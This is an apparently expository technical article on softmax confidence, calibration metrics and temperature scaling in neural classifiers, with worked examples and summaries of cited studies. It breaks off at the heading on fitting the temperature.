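# How softmax temperature and entropy penalties affect classifier confidence on atypical and mislabelled inputs

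## Classifier confidence, and the inputs on which it should be low

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for an image of a mole. Neural classifiers usually give a probability to every class, and the largest of these is the classifier's confidence. A hospital can use this confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a doctor, but only if it drops where the classifier is likely to be wrong, and often it does not. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, describes accurate modern networks as mostly overconfident.

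Two common remedies can lower a classifier's confidence. One divides the network's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, after training. The other adds an entropy penalty during training, a term that rewards spread-out probabilities. If confidence falls by the same amount on every input, the user learns nothing new about which answers to doubt.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, written z, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

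pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence is 0.67. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three probabilities. A gap of one always makes the higher class 2.72 times as probable as the lower.

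The entropy of a distribution, H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally. In the example it is 0.83 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but distributions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

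Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the label is the first class and 2.41 if it is the third. Gradient descent pushes the labelled class's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that class's probability. These pushes shrink as p approaches 1 but never reach zero, because a loss of zero would require an infinite gap between logits.

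Cross-entropy is nonetheless what statisticians call a proper loss, meaning that its average is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets out this definition for classifiers. If the same image appeared many times, labelled "dog" 70% of the time and "wolf" the rest, the average loss would be lowest at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But a training photograph typically appears once, with one label, and the loss is then lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of 1. According to Wang, a large network that already classifies its training data correctly keeps pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1, and its loss on new data starts to rise. Training pushes the network towards certainty in the given label even when that label is false.

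### Four kinds of difficult input

In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) formally defined different kinds of "hard" example, objecting that researchers had long treated them as one. A rare but valid example, such as a familiar object seen from an odd angle, lies in a region where the training distribution has low but nonzero probability. An out-of-distribution example, such as a photograph of a dog given to a network that reads digits, lies where that distribution has zero probability. They use "atypical" only for the rare, valid case. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses it more broadly, for any input with a low probability density under every class. The broader sense is more convenient here because both kinds of input are poorly represented in the training data.

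The appropriate confidence on an out-of-distribution input depends on what has changed. In covariate shift, the input still belongs to one of the classifier's K classes but differs in style, such as a cartoon of a dog instead of a photograph. Confidence should then match the probability that the prediction is correct. If the input belongs to none of the classes, which is called semantic shift, every prediction is wrong and confidence should be at its minimum, 1/K.

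The taxonomy of Seedat and colleagues has no separate category for ambiguous inputs, yet they matter a great deal for softmax. An input is ambiguous when well-informed observers would give it different labels. More training data removes unfamiliarity but not this disagreement. Uncertainty from ambiguity is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the contrast with a digit classifier. The classifier should split its probability when given a scrawl halfway between 1 and 7, and a softmax layer can learn to do so from overlapping classes in the training data. The classifier should also be unsure when given a picture of clothing, but a softmax layer on its own does not become less confident far from the training data.

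In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on a standard digit dataset with ambiguous digits added, then tested them on images of clothing. Softmax entropy was high on the ambiguous digits. On the clothing it was arbitrary, and the same image could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) reports that softmax-based scores identified ambiguous inputs well, while detectors that measure distance from the training data found out-of-distribution inputs but missed ambiguous ones. Low softmax confidence is therefore decent evidence that an input is ambiguous, but high confidence is poor evidence that it resembles the training data.

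A mislabelled example has the wrong label, but the input itself may be ordinary. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the ImageNet validation set, a standard computer vision test of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For example, a picture of a suspension bridge was labelled "pier". A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The validation set therefore contains at least three of the four kinds of example, and an average over the whole set combines them.

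A deployed classifier never receives a label, so its output cannot indicate whether a label is wrong. Calling a network "uncertain about a mislabelled example" therefore makes sense only for training or calibration data, and even there the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that the top probability is low, with probability spread over several classes, or that the recorded label has a low probability, which can happen even when the network is nearly certain of another class. For example, if an annotator has labelled a clear photograph of a dog "cat", a good output would be 0.98 for dog and 0.01 for cat, which is confident but gives the recorded label a very low probability. Here, "confidence" always means the top probability, not the probability of the recorded label.

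A method for finding label errors has to use the recorded label. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of a classifier's predictions on individual medical images through training. Entropy followed almost the same curve for a harmless mole mislabelled "melanoma" as for a difficult mole with the correct label. The two kinds of image differed in how often the prediction matched the recorded label. Predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagreed with their labels throughout training, while those for difficult, correctly labelled images alternated between agreement and disagreement.

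The probability that classifiers give to the recorded label only partly separates mislabelled inputs from atypical ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ranked the ImageNet validation images by the average of this probability across 66 classifiers. Among the lowest-ranked 4% or so, 58% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set by Guo's count, but about two in five were labelled correctly. Where data are sparse, the data alone may not be enough to tell the two apart. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) points out that if a region of input space holds only a few examples, from two classes, the odd one out could be a mistake or a valuable rare case.

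### The level of confidence

Researchers put two different tests to a confidence score. Calibration concerns its level. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of its predictions at confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other value. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions n in its bin:

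ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Two other measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss averaged over held-out data. The Brier score is the sum over classes of the squared difference between each probability and its ideal value, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the three-class example, it is 0.18 if the first class is the labelled one and 1.33 if the third is.

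NLL and the Brier score are both proper losses, and they measure more than calibration. Berta and colleagues restate a known result that splits any proper loss into calibration error and the uncertainty about the label that remains once the prediction is known. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show why the second part matters in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. On a dataset of half dogs and half cats, a model that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its ECE is zero, while its NLL and Brier score are poor.

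### The order of confidence

The other test is whether wrong answers receive lower confidence than right ones, whatever the actual values. Selective classification depends on this ordering, because the system answers only if confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the input. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold traces out a risk-coverage curve. With a good ordering, risk stays low until coverage is nearly complete.

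The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the ordering in one number. Applied to errors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It ignores how many errors there are, which does no harm when the models being compared are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in this case, one model's ROC curve dominates another's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. When accuracies differ, people often compare areas under the risk-coverage curve instead. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence, and proposes counting accepted errors as a share of all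 inputs, not just of accepted inputs.

Many papers also report an AUROC for distinguishing in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, which is a different task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*) compared ImageNet photographs that have several valid labels with images from classes outside ImageNet. Uncertainty scores from softmax classifiers separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6, because high uncertainty is appropriate for both. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that AUROC also depends on the kind of shift in the test data.

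### Ten predictions, three scores

An invented example shows that confidence can match accuracy on average without ranking right predictions above wrong ones, and the reverse. A two-class model makes ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, which represent a much larger sample with the same proportions. The flat score gives every prediction 0.70. The sharp score falls from 0.99 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 and happens to rank all the right predictions first. The lowered score subtracts 0.245 from each sharp score.

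| | Flat | Sharp | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, seven right answers | 0.70 each | 0.99 to 0.93 | 0.745 to 0.685 |
| Confidence, three wrong answers | 0.70 each | 0.92 to 0.90 | 0.675 to 0.655 |
| ECE, five equal bins | 0 | 0.245 | 0 |
| NLL | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 30% | 0% | 0% |

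The flat score passes the calibration test and fails the ordering test completely; its 30% risk assumes that one breaks the ties at random. The sharp score does the reverse, and it also loses to the flat one on NLL and Brier score, although it is the only one of the two that could tell a user which answers to check. Subtracting a constant repairs its ECE and leaves its ordering exactly as it was. No such adjustment can help the flat score, which has no ordering to preserve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the general point that recalibration which keeps the order of the confidences cannot improve selective classification. (Temperature scaling, it adds, can change the order slightly.)

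The lowered score also shows how bins can hide miscalibration. All ten values fall between 0.6 and 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy both equal 0.70, so the ECE is zero. Adding a bin edge at 0.68 separates the right answers (accuracy 1, average confidence 0.715) from the wrong ones (accuracy 0, average confidence 0.665), and the ECE rises to 0.40. Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in a recalibrated ImageNet network, where 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

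Finer bins have their own problem, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in bins with few examples count as miscalibration and raise the estimate. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator of the true calibration error is accurate in every case, however large the sample. A small difference in ECE between two methods is therefore weak evidence by itself that one is better calibrated. If a classifier is overconfident on rare cases and underconfident on common ones in the same bin, these errors can also cancel, and the ECE may reflect neither.

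## Why an unscaled softmax can be confident about a confused input

A trained network can produce wide gaps between its logits, and therefore high confidence, on inputs that it has little basis for classifying. Some causes of this raise confidence on nearly every input, while others do the most harm where training data are sparse.

### Scale acts as certainty

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67. Multiplying them by three gives 6, 3 and 0, which have the same order and proportions, but the confidence rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.21. Multiplying the original logits by ten gives a confidence of 0.99995. The scale of the logits therefore sets how certain the output looks, and the softmax formula does not tie that scale to how often the network is right.

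Adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, which depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose that each logit measures how strongly an image shows the features of one class. An image with strong features of all three classes might get 12, 11 and 10, and an image with almost no features of any class might get −10, −11 and −12. The confidence is 0.67 for both, so it does not show whether the evidence was strong or weak overall. A class with weak support can still get high confidence if the others have even less support. For example, logits of −10, −16 and −16 give a confidence of 0.995. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the output cannot express "none of these" except by an even split, which requires equal logits.

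### Why training widens the gaps

Cross-entropy rewards a larger scale whenever the network already has the right answer. To see this, write the logits as z = s·u, where u is a fixed pattern and s is the scale. For an example with label y, the loss L and its slope with respect to s are:

L = log Σⱼ exp(s·uⱼ) − s·u_y

dL/ds = Σₖ pₖuₖ − u_y

The sum in the second line is an average of the pattern, weighted by the predicted probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so if the labelled class has the top logit, the slope is negative at every scale and increasing the scale always reduces the loss. With the pattern (2, 1, 0), tripling the scale cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.05 if the label is the first class, but raises it from 2.41 to 6.05 if the label is the third.

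Training examples that the network gets wrong therefore limit the scale. In a two-class problem where the network gives every example the same gap and classifies a share a of them correctly, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(a / (1 − a)). This gap is 2.2 when the network gets 90% of its training examples right and 4.6 when it gets 99% right, and the resulting confidence equals a. At 100%, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so there is no best gap. Accuracy on new data does not affect the calculation. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) recall the same result for linear models, that gradient descent sends the weights towards infinity and the outputs towards 0 and 1 if a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly.

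The gaps are already large by the time training stops. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) trained a ResNeXt-50 convolutional network on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They averaged the highest and second-highest logits over the training images. The last two columns below are calculated from those averages.

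| Training data | Mean top logit | Mean second logit | Gap | Odds of top class over second at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.58 | 0.37 | 14.2 | 1.5 million to 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.62 | 5.46 | 13.2 | 520,000 to 1 |
| SVHN | 11.53 | −4.19 | 15.7 | 6.7 million to 1 |

These are averages over training images, and gaps on new images can be smaller. But the same weights produce the logits for both, so the logits for a confused input are also on an inflated scale. Suppose a new photograph mixes cat and dog features, and its gap is 4.7, a third of the CIFAR-10 average. If the other classes are negligible, the confidence is still 0.99. Mislabelled training images limit the scale only until the network has memorised them.

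### Network size, regularisation and test loss

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to overconfidence by comparing two networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, an older network with five layers, had an average confidence that closely matched its accuracy. A newer 110-layer residual network (ResNet) was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Bai and colleagues quote an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72% for another network in the 2017 study.

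Guo, Pleiss and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet or filters to each layer. Batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept reducing the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet well past the point of best accuracy. That fits the account of scale above, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits. The researchers said they could not claim that any of these factors caused the changes in calibration.

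Their training curves show the mechanism more directly. When they cut the learning rate of a 110-layer ResNet at epoch 250, its test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. Over the following epochs, NLL rose again while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The two can diverge because test error doesn't measure how confident the model is in its mistakes.

In an invented example with the same error rates, the network at first gives the true class a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.05 when it is wrong. At 29% error, its NLL is 0.94. Later it gives the true class 0.99 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. Its error has fallen to 27%, but its NLL has doubled to 1.87, almost entirely because of the confident mistakes.

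Developers who choose a network by its test error will therefore keep the overconfident version. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes much of classifiers' miscalibration to this habit. According to the paper, developers of language models instead watch the test loss and stop training before it rises. The base language models in its experiments were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. On this view, overconfidence depends on when training stops and not on network size as such.

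### Newer architectures

Calibration on standard photographs did not get worse as networks grew and became more accurate, although the 2017 results suggested it would. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which do not use the convolutional filters of a ResNet, were among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but still had somewhat higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images. On heavily corrupted images, the larger models were usually better calibrated.

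The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. Versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling. The researchers suggested that architecture matters most, though they had not isolated which part of it. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also ranked a ViT above a ResNet for calibration on ImageNet, using a different measure and images whose brightness was varied by up to 50% in either direction.

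Some later networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for all three recent designs it tested, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the recent designs and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

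This result is weaker than it looks. Unfamiliar images raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the error in a network that starts out underconfident. Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same effect in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, and warned that such models are not better calibrated in general. It was also the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, which softens the training targets and so lowers confidence. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes in their own models, such as architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation.

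The ImageNet pattern also did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. On corrupted skin images, ECE again rose with the error rate for every architecture, including the recent ones. Architecture alone therefore cannot explain the newer networks' cautious predictions on ImageNet.

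Pretraining may matter more than Minderer and colleagues' comparison suggests. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. The two findings are compatible because Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of data among pretrained networks, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained networks with ones without pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues' pretrained networks also came from different training methods.

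Pretrained networks can also be overconfident. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a fine-tuned text classifier was overconfident by 4.8 percentage points when trained on 5% of the training data and by 6.6 points when trained on all of it, even though the trainer refitted its temperatures each time. Calibration varied about as much between repeated runs as between data sizes, so the result is not evidence that more data makes overconfidence worse, but it does show that more data doesn't always remove it. Users can't tell from a network's age, size or accuracy whether it is overconfident, so they have to measure its calibration on data similar to what it will process in use.

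### Overconfidence in a small, correct model

Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression can be overconfident, as large networks that fit their training data perfectly can be. Logistic regression is softmax with two classes and a linear score, and it gives the first class a probability σ(w·x), where x is the input, w is a list of weights and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). They assumed favourable conditions, in which the labels come from such a model with true weights w\* and there are many more training examples, n, than input dimensions, d. They also assumed that the inputs are Gaussian and that training minimises cross-entropy with no penalty on the weights. As n and d grow together with d/n fixed at a small value, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n.

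The proof considers all the inputs to which the fitted model gives the same logit t, and asks what their true logits are. Writing ŵ for the fitted weights and θ for the angle between ŵ and w\*, the answer is:

true logit = r·t + noise, where r = ‖w\*‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖

The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ‖w\*‖ sin θ. Both terms make the fitted model overconfident.

The factor r is below 1, so the fitted logits are too large on average. The fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the training sample as well as the real signal, so their norm is too large for the signal they capture. This part of the error is purely one of scale, and dividing every logit by a suitable constant would correct it.

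The noise arises because the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction and so miss some of the evidence. It averages to zero in the logits but not in the probabilities, because σ flattens as the logit rises. For example, if the fitted logit is 2 and the true logit is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the true probability averages 0.84, while the model's probability is 0.88. Bai and colleagues worked out both effects for small d/n and showed that their sum is always positive.

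In simulations with 100 dimensions, the model was overconfident at every ratio the researchers tried, from 100 examples per dimension down to four, and its overconfidence grew as data became scarcer. A linear classifier they trained on 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes was also overconfident. To rule out that this happened only because a linear model was wrong for photographs, they generated new labels from the fitted model and trained again. The overconfidence became more severe.

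The theorem covers only training without regularisation, and a penalty on the weights generally reduces the error. The result also depends on the shape of σ. Bai and colleagues constructed a different σ that makes the fitted model slightly underconfident, though in their simulations only at confidences between 0.50 and 0.51. If d stays fixed while n grows, overconfidence and underconfidence become about equally likely.

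Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, extended the analysis to two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. They found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The calibration of the best-regularised classifiers did not steadily improve or worsen as the number of parameters grew, so more parameters do not always mean more overconfidence, even in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

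### Far from the training data

Bai and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Many networks have the further defect of making high-confidence predictions on inputs far from those data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs, but not transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

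A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The line can cross only finitely many regions, so beyond some point it stays in one region for good. There the logit of class k is

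zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are constants of that region. The gap between the top class m and any other class k is

z_m − zₖ = α(v_m − vₖ)·x + (a_m − aₖ)

and it grows in proportion to α without limit. The confidence therefore approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical vₖ in the region, a condition that ordinary training is very unlikely to break.

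Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature T divides the gap between two classes by T, but if the original gap grows without limit, so does the scaled gap, and confidence still approaches 1. A higher temperature only means that the gap must be larger before confidence gets close to 1. For example, if the gap is 0.5α, confidence without scaling reaches 0.99 at a gap of 4.6, where α = 9.2. With T = 3, it reaches 0.99 at α = 27.6.

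This confidence comes from the linear growth of the logits, not from softmax alone. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero and every class gets a probability of about 1/K. Another remedy is to keep the ReLU network and add an extra class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, with a suitable design, the extra class dominates far from the data, so the original classes cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence there.

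Pixel values have a fixed range, so a real image cannot move infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem does not apply to it directly. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the confidence of trained networks on images from other datasets and on smoothed random noise. MNIST, in the first row below, is a set of handwritten digits. They also multiplied random noise beyond the valid pixel range until confidence reached 99.9%, and the last column gives the median factor this required.

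| Trained on | Confidence on its own test images | Confidence on other datasets | Confidence on noise | Factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

Average confidence on unrelated images was lower than on familiar ones, but far above the right value of 0.1 for ten classes. It was still of some use in telling them apart, and for the CIFAR-10 network it separated the network's own test images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85. Confidence no longer helped to identify noise images once the researchers had altered them to maximise it. Average confidence on these altered images rounded to 1.000 for all four networks, which is higher than each network's average on its own test images. Even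 after the researchers brought the multiplied noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images had a confidence above 0.95.

### Unfamiliar images of known classes

Random noise is an extreme case. More often, a deployed classifier receives an unusual member of a class it was trained on, such as a dog of a breed missing from its training data. Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tested this with four tasks in which every unfamiliar image belonged to one of the classifier's classes.

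For gender recognition, they trained on faces aged 18 to 59 and treated younger and older faces as unfamiliar. For cats and dogs, they held back eight breeds. For four animal groups (mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians), they held back half of the subclasses in each group. For object recognition, they trained on one collection of Flickr photographs and tested on another with the same 20 classes. They used an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on pictures of places and averaged the results over ten runs.

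| Task | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| Animal group | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 |
| Objects | 19.5% | 45.5% | 0.005 | 0.010 |

(The error for objects is 1 minus mean average precision, a score for ranking images by class, so it is not comparable with the other three.)

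In the first three tasks, confidence fell much less than accuracy. In the gender task, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 85.3%, while average confidence fell only from about 98.5% to 96%, if overconfidence accounts for the whole ECE. Among predictions with at least 99% confidence, the gender classifier was 12 times as likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar age group as on a familiar one. The object classifier stayed well calibrated, probably because its two collections were so alike.

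Li and Hoiem's explanation is that cross-entropy constrains the predicted probabilities only where there are training examples, so elsewhere the network's output can be almost anything. A correction fitted on familiar data has the same limitation. When they fitted a temperature on familiar faces, the gender classifier's ECE fell from 0.013 to 0.004 on those faces, but only from 0.109 to 0.087 on the unfamiliar ones.

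## Temperature scaling: what dividing the logits changes

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature leaves the network's weights unchanged. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, and lower ones sharpen them. The table shows the results for the logits 6, 3 and 0 at three temperatures.

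| T | Logits after division | Probabilities | Odds of first class over second | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | 20.1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2.7 | 0.83 |

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two classes, and a temperature of 3 takes the cube root. As T grows, all the probabilities approach 1/K. As T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. If the logits are unavailable, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer.

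### Why entropy rises with temperature

The entropies in the table rise with T, and a short derivation shows that they always do. Write Z for the sum Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) and m for the mean logit under the tempered probabilities, Σₖ pₖzₖ. Since log pₖ = zₖ / T − log Z, the entropy is

H = log Z − m / T

When T changes, log Z changes at the rate −m / T². The term −m / T changes at the rate m / T² − (1 / T) dm/dT. The two m / T² terms cancel, which leaves −(1 / T) dm/dT. Raising the temperature moves probability towards classes with lower logits, so m falls, at a rate equal to the variance of the logits divided by T². Therefore

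dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

where the variance is also taken under the tempered probabilities. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the logits are equal. For the logits 6, 3 and 0 it is 0.49, 2.41 and 3.82 at the three temperatures, so entropy rises at rates of 0.49, 0.30 and 0.14 per unit of temperature.

A higher temperature lowers confidence by different amounts on different inputs. With two classes, doubling the temperature reduces a confidence of 0.88 by 15 percentage points and a confidence of 0.99 by 8 points. If the gap between the logits is 14.2, the average for CIFAR-10 training images in Chidambaram and Ge's network, confidence falls by less than a tenth of a point. The size of the fall depends only on the logits, so an input with a wide gap keeps its high confidence while a less confident prediction loses more, regardless of which is more likely to be wrong.

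*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature increases the spread in the sense of majorisation, which is a stronger condition than higher entropy. Majorisation compares the running totals of two distributions, each sorted from largest probability to smallest. The first majorises the second if each of its running totals is at least as large as the corresponding total of the second. In the example, the running totals are 0.950, 0.998 and 1 at T = 1, and 0.786, 0.961 and 1 at T = 2, so the colder distribution majorises the hotter one.

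Many pairs of distributions have no such order. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a higher top probability than (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) but also a higher entropy, so the two measures rank their uncertainty differently. Changing the temperature on one input never causes this conflict, because top probability, entropy and most other measures of uncertainty all shift towards more certainty or all towards less.

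This guarantee applies to one input at a time. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the average predicted share of each class can become more uneven as T rises. Suppose a classifier's logits favour class A by 10 on half of its inputs and class B by 4 on the other half. The average probability of A is 0.51 at T = 1 but 0.60 at T = 4, because the predictions for B lose more confidence. Scaling therefore changes estimates of class frequency made by averaging the probabilities.

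### The closest distribution with the required entropy

Temperature scaling spreads out a distribution p with the smallest change needed to reach a chosen entropy. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ), where q is the new distribution. Mattei and Loureiro trace this result back to at least 1978. The result requires p to have a single most probable class and to give every class some probability.

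In one example, the network's output p is (0.01, 0.09, 0.90), with an entropy of 0.36, and the target entropy is 0.9. A temperature of about 2.7 reaches this target and gives (0.12, 0.26, 0.62). Mixing p with a uniform distribution to reach the same entropy gives about (0.16, 0.20, 0.64), but this has a divergence from p of 0.38, compared with 0.34 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling also keeps more of the network's preference between the two less likely classes, which the mixture makes almost equally probable.

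The result doesn't help to choose the target. Temperature scaling applies the same T to every input, and each input's resulting entropy depends on its logits.

### The only linear rescaling that keeps every prediction

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. More flexible methods can change the predictions. With K classes, matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b is a vector of length K. Vector scaling is a simpler version, with one multiplier and one offset per class.

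Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of the form Wz + b that preserves the predicted class for every possible set of logits. The proof uses ties. If all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place, and the classes still have to tie after the rescaling, so all the entries of b must be equal. Applying the same argument to logits where only two or three classes tie shows that the new logit of class k must have the form

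βzₖ + c

where β is a positive number that is the same for every input and class, and c can vary between inputs but is the same for all classes. Softmax ignores c, so only the multiplication by β remains, and that is temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

A more flexible method that never changes a prediction therefore has to be non-linear. For example, a second network can choose a different temperature for each input. However, a rescaling that does change predictions could also raise accuracy if it corrects a bias towards one class.

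Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of classes within each input, but with three or more classes it can change how inputs rank by confidence. With two classes, it preserves both rankings, and Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that any improvement in expected log loss then comes entirely from better calibration.

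### Fitting the temperature

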